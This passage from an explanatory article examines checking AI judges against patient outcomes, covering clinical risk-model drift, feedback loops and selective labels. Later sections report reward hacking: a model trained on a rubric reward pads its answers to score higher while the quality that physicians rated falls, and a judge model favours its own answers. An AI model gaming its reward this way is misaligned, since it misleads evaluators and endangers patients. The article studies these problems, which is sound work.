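The journal accepted the Kenyan trial's paper on 2 June 2026, 58 weeks after the first patient enrolled. Enrolment took 12 weeks, and follow-up of the last patients took two more. Agweyu and colleagues submitted the paper about 20 weeks after that, and review took another 24 weeks.

Very little of the delay therefore came from waiting for the outcome itself. A company correcting its own judge would not have to wait for journal publication and could have had these results in 2025, but it could not have sped up the collection of enough failures to learn from.

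The trial used a version of GPT-4o that was out of date well before the paper appeared. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), published while the trial's last patients were still in follow-up, described the GPT-4o version used in the first study as already overtaken. By June 2026, researchers were testing GPT-5.5 on medical questions. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better.

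Even after the model has been replaced, a developer could use the trial's records to test a new judge. The judge would score the old notes, and the developer would check its scores against what happened to those patients. This works because each outcome followed the care the patient actually received. The old outcomes can't show how patients would have done if a newer model had advised their officers.

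### How far medical judges agree with clinicians

Korom and colleagues also had two learned judges, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate visits using the physicians' instructions. On whether an officer had made an error in taking the patient's history, each judge agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other (κ of 0.28 and 0.31, against 0.26), which meets the usual standard for a judge. But both judges overstated the tool's benefit relative to the physicians' ratings, with GPT-4.1 finding 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the AI group and o3 finding 19.1% fewer, compared with the physicians' 12.7%.

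Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people work towards it. Officers in the AI group revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and two other OpenAI models then graded them. Schultzberg described this problem, in which a judge treats two versions differently and so misstates the gap between them.

But the physicians may instead have misjudged the size of the effect. Suppose the true error rate fell from 40% to 32%, a reduction of a fifth. If physicians caught every error but also wrongly flagged a quarter of the good visits in both groups, they would report error rates of 55% and 49%, a reduction of only 11%. Such mistakes are plausible because agreement among the physicians was low. More ratings of the same kind could not show which explanation is right.

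*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with specialists. The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool. 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general models, each on questions from their own specialty. The three general models then judged the same pairs of answers.

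The judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, but ranked the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over five criteria, τ was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three judges gave −0.07.

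With only four systems, τ is a coarse measure, since swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.67. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so some of these disagreements hardly matter. GPT-5.5's disagreements with the physicians do matter, because it strongly favoured its own answers, which they had ranked last on every criterion. A hospital choosing a single product might have done well to trust these judges, but a developer choosing between two middling versions would not.

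OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only about 1% of those it contacted completed it. None of the paper's authors work for the company, and physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin. The conflict of interest matters more for which product won than for how the judges compared with the physicians.

Judges did worse in an audit of German hospital documents. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as judges of summaries and patient letters that experts had already rated. Replacing the experts with judges changed 57% of the score categories and 42% of the winners in paired comparisons. Swapping the order of the two texts in a pair reversed between 17% and 34% of the judges' verdicts. The best judge missed about a tenth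 of the clinically harmful errors, and the worst missed 87%. The judge that caught the most errors also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, so a hospital that chose its judge by agreement alone would have passed it over.

The scoping review by Li and colleagues reports more favourable results. Across the studies that reported each measure, the median agreement with experts was 83%, the median κ was 0.78 and the median correlation was 0.69. These figures depend heavily on which experts serve as the standard. In one study the review describes, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

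### Has anyone validated a medical judge on patient outcomes?

Li and colleagues report no study, among the 134 they reviewed, that compared an AI judge's ratings with what later happened to patients. They recorded whether each study compared the judge with human experts but had no category for patient outcomes, so they could have missed such a study. However, their detailed account of validation methods doesn't mention one. Most of the evidence they reviewed comes from archived cases and benchmarks.

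Li and colleagues recommend running judges in "silent mode", where the judge scores real cases as they happen but clinicians don't see the scores. Penda already did this during the 2025 study, when AI Consult also graded the visits of clinicians who did not have access to it and stored the colours without showing them. About 7,300 of those patients later told Penda whether they felt better, and roughly 315 said they did not. Comparing their answers with the hidden colours would give an AUC with a margin of error of about ±0.03, much tighter than the trial's 2,000 rated visits allow. However, whether patients say they feel better is a weak measure of outcome, given how they responded to unnecessary drugs.

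Korom and colleagues reviewed the most serious cases. Penda's staff filed five safety reports about patients whose clinicians could not see AI Consult's warnings. In three of these cases, the tool had raised red warnings that might have prevented the harm if someone had acted on them. One concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died. But about 40% of all visits in that group ended with a hidden red warning, so at least three of five reports would involve one by chance about a third of the time.

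## How using a judge changes the evidence that would correct it

Hospitals began checking risk scores against patients' outcomes long before anyone used a language model as a judge. A risk model uses facts such as age and blood test results to estimate the chance that a patient will die or return to hospital. Hospitals correct it as the loop would correct a judge, by waiting for outcomes and adjusting the scores. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has reported risk-adjusted death rates for intensive care since 2005. It recalibrates the model behind them every year, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*.

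Such upkeep is unusual. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use and found that only 13% had been updated since.

### How risk models drift

Risk models tend to lose calibration before they lose discrimination. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes work by Davis and colleagues, who built models on VA admissions from 2003 to predict kidney injury in hospital and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with an AUC of around 0.75, but they increasingly overstated the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted much further. In Britain and Ireland, its average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011,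 while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

How much calibration a model loses over time depends partly on its type. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared seven methods on VA admissions and found that random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions did.

More recent evidence comes from a VA score that flags the 10% of veterans most likely to die or be hospitalized within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 5 million veterans a year and found no significant drift before the pandemic. But the share of flagged veterans who died or were hospitalized fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, adding about 18,000 false alarms.

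The score seems to have ranked veterans about equally well in both years, because the flagged tenth included about 48% of those with bad outcomes each year. Bad outcomes had become about a fifth rarer, possibly because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. If so, some veterans who needed a hospital but stayed away would be recorded as having good outcomes, and recalibrating to those records would make the score underestimate risk in a normal year.

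### Three ways to update a model

The smallest update changes one number. Statisticians work with log-odds, the logarithm of a prediction's odds, and add the same constant a to everyone's:

new log-odds = a + old log-odds

This intercept update multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, just like the base-rate correction for replication forecasts. In EuroSCORE's case, it would have had to divide the odds by about three by 2011, turning a predicted risk of 30% into about 12%. A second option also changes the slope b:

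new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, which helps when a model is overconfident. Neither update changes the order of patients as long as b is positive. A full refit re-estimates every predictor's weight, so it can change the order, but it needs far more data.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tried all three on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on data from patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it with each new quarter's patients, about 456 people and 60 deaths at a time.

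| Update every quarter | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |

Refitting the model on 60 deaths did no better than leaving it unchanged. When each refit used patients from the latest two years instead, refitting matched recalibration's Brier score. The gains were modest. About 13% of the later patients died, so predicting 13% for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.115. Recalibration therefore mostly corrected the average prediction of a model that could barely distinguish patients who would die from those who would survive.

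Schnellinger and colleagues also tested each update on the next quarter's patients, although a real registry would have had to wait a year for the outcomes used to make it. The wait might have made little difference here, since updating only every two years still gave a Brier score of 0.114. Late corrections can still be useful when drift is this slow.

Other studies also find refitting risky with few outcomes. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, refitting on 250 labelled teenagers, of whom typically 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, lowered the AUC by about 0.04 compared with the unchanged score. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) includes an example model of complications in pre-eclampsia with ten numbers to estimate. The model needed about 1,000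 patients to have a 90% chance of being well calibrated, even though about two thirds of the patients had the outcome. A rare outcome would require many more.

Recalibrating when nothing has changed can do slight harm. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating made calibration slightly worse when the event rate was constant. Hospitals also have to decide whose outcomes to pool. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that experts who recommend recalibrating to "local needs" disagree on whether local means a continent, a country or a district. A developer who pools outcomes from 500 hospitals has plenty of data to correct a judge, but the resulting correction may be wrong for each hospital.

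### Preventing the harm makes the warning look wrong

When hospitals act on a risk model's predictions, they change the patient outcomes that would later be used to correct the model. Suppose a hospital has an accurate model of readmission risk, its nurses phone the 200 patients at highest risk, and the calls halve those patients' risk.

| Patients | Risk without calls | Do nurses call? | Readmitted | Recorded rate |
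|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at high risk | 40% | yes | 40 | 20% |
| 300 at medium risk | 25% | no | 75 | 25% |
| 500 at low risk | 10% | no | 50 | 10% |

The calls prevent 40 of the 80 readmissions the model predicted among high-risk patients, so half of the predicted cases look like false alarms. If the hospital refits the model on these records, the high-risk patients will appear safer than the medium-risk ones. The nurses will then call 200 medium-risk patients instead, and total readmissions will rise from 165 to 180. The following year's records would make the high-risk group look riskier again, and the nurses would go back to calling those patients.

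*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models whose warnings lead to the most successful treatment may end up looking the least accurate. A judge that screens discharge plans would have the same problem. If it scores a plan 0.30 and a doctor then rewrites the plan, the patient's good result is evidence about the new version. A hospital that records this result as the outcome of the plan that scored 0.30 will conclude that the judge was too harsh.

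In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of loop with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors acted on a warning and how well the treatment worked. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, a single retraining of a mortality model cut its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) by 9% to 39%.

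Using one model can also distort the data for another. The mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower when Vaid and colleagues built it after the hospital had started using a kidney injury model. So other AI tools that have already changed patients' care could make a hospital's outcomes misleading for correcting a judge, even if the hospital has never used one.

### Withholding treatment makes a wrong warning look right

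The opposite error is harder to notice because the outcomes appear to confirm the prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. A hospital offers it only to patients whose chance of survival, as predicted by a model, is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a stem-cell transplant patient, so she doesn't get the machine, and she dies. After several years of such refusals, the retrained model predicts 0% for patients like her. The machine may have improved enough by then to save them, but the hospital would have no way to see this in its data because none of them had been treated with it.

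Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a severe version of this problem with about 31,000 intensive care patients, of whom about 10% had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor believed it, the simulation changed the patient's outcome to death. They set the model to raise false alarms for 20% of survivors. If doctors always trusted the model, then for every 1,000 patients, the next training set would contain 180 false deaths, from the 900 survivors, and only 100 real ones.

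With each update, the model raised more false alarms. In one test its AUC stayed level because the ranking of patients hardly changed while the alarm threshold moved. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem. Retraining on the latest year alone, which earlier work had recommended for keeping up with changes in hospital records, was among the worst methods. A random forest left unchanged after 1997 did better than one updated every year on the altered outcomes.

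Adam and colleagues call this a worst case, since a wrong prediction would rarely lead to the patient's death. False alarms grew more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. Discarding every flagged patient from the new data worked best of the three fixes they tried, but the model then gets no new data on the patients it rates as highest risk.

### Recovering what would have happened

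One remedy is to record what staff did in response to each score. If the nurses in the example reached only 150 of the 200 high-risk patients, the hospital could look at the other 50 separately. About 20 of them, or 40%, would return, as the model predicted. But this works only if these 50 patients were otherwise similar to the 150 the nurses reached. If many had no phone because they had no home, their readmission rate would have been higher anyway.

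Withholding the intervention from a random group avoids that problem. If the nurses skip 20 of the 200 high-risk patients at random, about eight of the 20 will return, which is again 40%. But skipping them causes about four extra readmissions, and the 95% interval still runs from roughly 22% to 61%, so the hospital would have to continue the experiment for years or share it with other hospitals. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomizing whole units or hospitals, but warn that such trials can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. Penda Health had a similar comparison group when it hid AI Consult's colours from half of its clinicians.

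The third remedy is causal adjustment. The model predicts whether a patient would return if called and whether she would return if not called, rather than just whether she will return. Researchers can estimate both from ordinary records by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. Like comparisons of archived plans, these estimates depend on how complete the records are. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when they use a model if they want to keep building new ones.

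### Refused cases have no outcome

Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome from happening, so archives contain no outcomes for plans that no doctor chose. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem, called selective labels, in a 2017 paper that used bail as its main example. A court judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the court learns whether he would come back only if she releases him.

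Training or testing a model only on released defendants can mislead, because court judges see things that aren't in the files. A judge may have released a man with a bad record because his employer came to court and vouched for him. So among defendants with bad records, those released may be safer than those jailed, and a model trained only on the released group would underestimate the risk of the jailed group.

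Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution that uses differences between court judges who receive similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 miss their trial. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 miss it. Researchers can have the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. If six of those ten missed their trial, the model's 80 releases include 12 missed trials, compared with the stricter judge's 14. This comparison works because the lenient judge released all 90. It can't show how the ten people she jailed would have behaved.

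An AI judge that decides which discharge plans reach the ward creates the same gap. The hospital can find out that the judge approved a bad plan, because the patient may return, but not that it rejected a good one, because no patient follows that plan. Repeated correction could then make the judge stricter about the kinds of plan it approves without ever teaching it to accept a kind it wrongly rejects. To find these wrongful rejections, the hospital could use a random sample of the rejected plans that its doctors consider safe. This is the reverse of the randomized audits that companies can run on approved product changes.

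### Training leads to outputs that nobody has checked

When hospital staff only read a judge's scores, they change the evidence through how they act on those scores. Training an AI system on the scores also changes the plans themselves, and can change why a plan scores well. Suppose there are two kinds of plan that score 0.90. Sound plans keep 80% of patients out of hospital, while padded plans, which mention everything on the rubric but bury the important instruction, keep 55% out.

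| Plans scoring 0.90 | Sound | Padded | Patients who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| After training | 30% | 70% | 62.5% |

The hospital's recalibration map was accurate before training, when 0.90 meant a 75% chance. After training, its estimate is 12.5 points too high, although the judge, the rubric and the patients are the same. The new score lies well within the range that the hospital had labelled, so a warning about unfamiliar scores would not be triggered.

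*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar change in medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a rubric reward that added up points for separate criteria. On HealthBench questions, the model's coverage, the usual score on each question's own rubric, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness, scored on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers did not use in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An order-preserving map would have converted the higher coverage into a prediction of better answers.

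The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying a referral in verbose text. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call emergency services.

The researchers traced the fall mainly to the way the reward added up points. When they edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Limiting length made answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness score, which was 27.1. The score reached 34.9 when the same criteria were grouped and an answer earned points only if it met a whole group. It reached 36.7 when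 the judge gave one overall grade, the method that had also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

None of these versions came close to the untrained model's 54.1. But that model scored higher partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics required, so it was not better in every respect. The effect also varied by subject, and in creative and other writing, the same kind of training raised appropriateness by 16 points.

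Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them, and no patient followed the advice. The criteria therefore provide a second, independent measure of quality, not an outcome. Two models that compared the answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's answers more often, in 66% and 94% of pairs. The fall is therefore unlikely to have come from one odd set of criteria, but it is still unknown whether patients would have fared worse.

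### Updating the judge during training

Developers can respond by updating the judge as the system changes. Anthropic did this as early as 2022, when it collected fresh human comparisons and, about once a week, retrained both its assistant and its reward model, a judge trained on people's choices between answers.

In 2025 Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested how well repeated updating works, using simulated preferences so they could measure the true reward. The gap between the reward model's score and the true one tended to shrink over successive rounds, but the gains became smaller each time. Systems that had learned to exploit an early reward model often failed to recover unless training restarted from the original model. This favours updating early, before the system has changed much.

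In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) updated a rubric instead. They first trained a model on HealthBench with a small judge, and its reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell. To find out why, they deleted the content that a criterion required from answers that had earned credit. GPT-4o mini still gave credit for that criterion 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 70% of the time.

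Fan and Yoon's method pauses training at intervals to reword vague criteria and give more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing. A model trained this way scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than one trained with an unchanging judge on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with an answer key. Some of this gain may come from other changes, because they also made the judge check that each answer contained the required content. They accepted a new wording only if it brought the judge closer to a set of reference judgments, which were available immediately.

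Late outcomes can't keep up with training against a judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical training and checked the model at intervals. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end of the 300-step run. Each step used 64 questions and eight answers to each, so the judge had graded 25,600 answers by step 50. With a model this small, those 50 steps probably took only hours. A hospital that discharges ten patients a day would need about seven years to try as many plans.

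A correction needs only a sample of outcomes, but collecting one takes time. If the hospital stopped training after a short burst, used the new plans for 200 patients and waited 30 days for the last result, each round would take 50 days, which allows about seven rounds a year. Pooling many hospitals would raise that only to about 12, because each round would still include the 30-day wait.

Developers can instead keep the system close to the outputs that the hospital has already checked. They often do this with a penalty that grows as the trained model's answers become less like the original model's. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong enough penalty restored appropriateness but almost stopped the model from learning.
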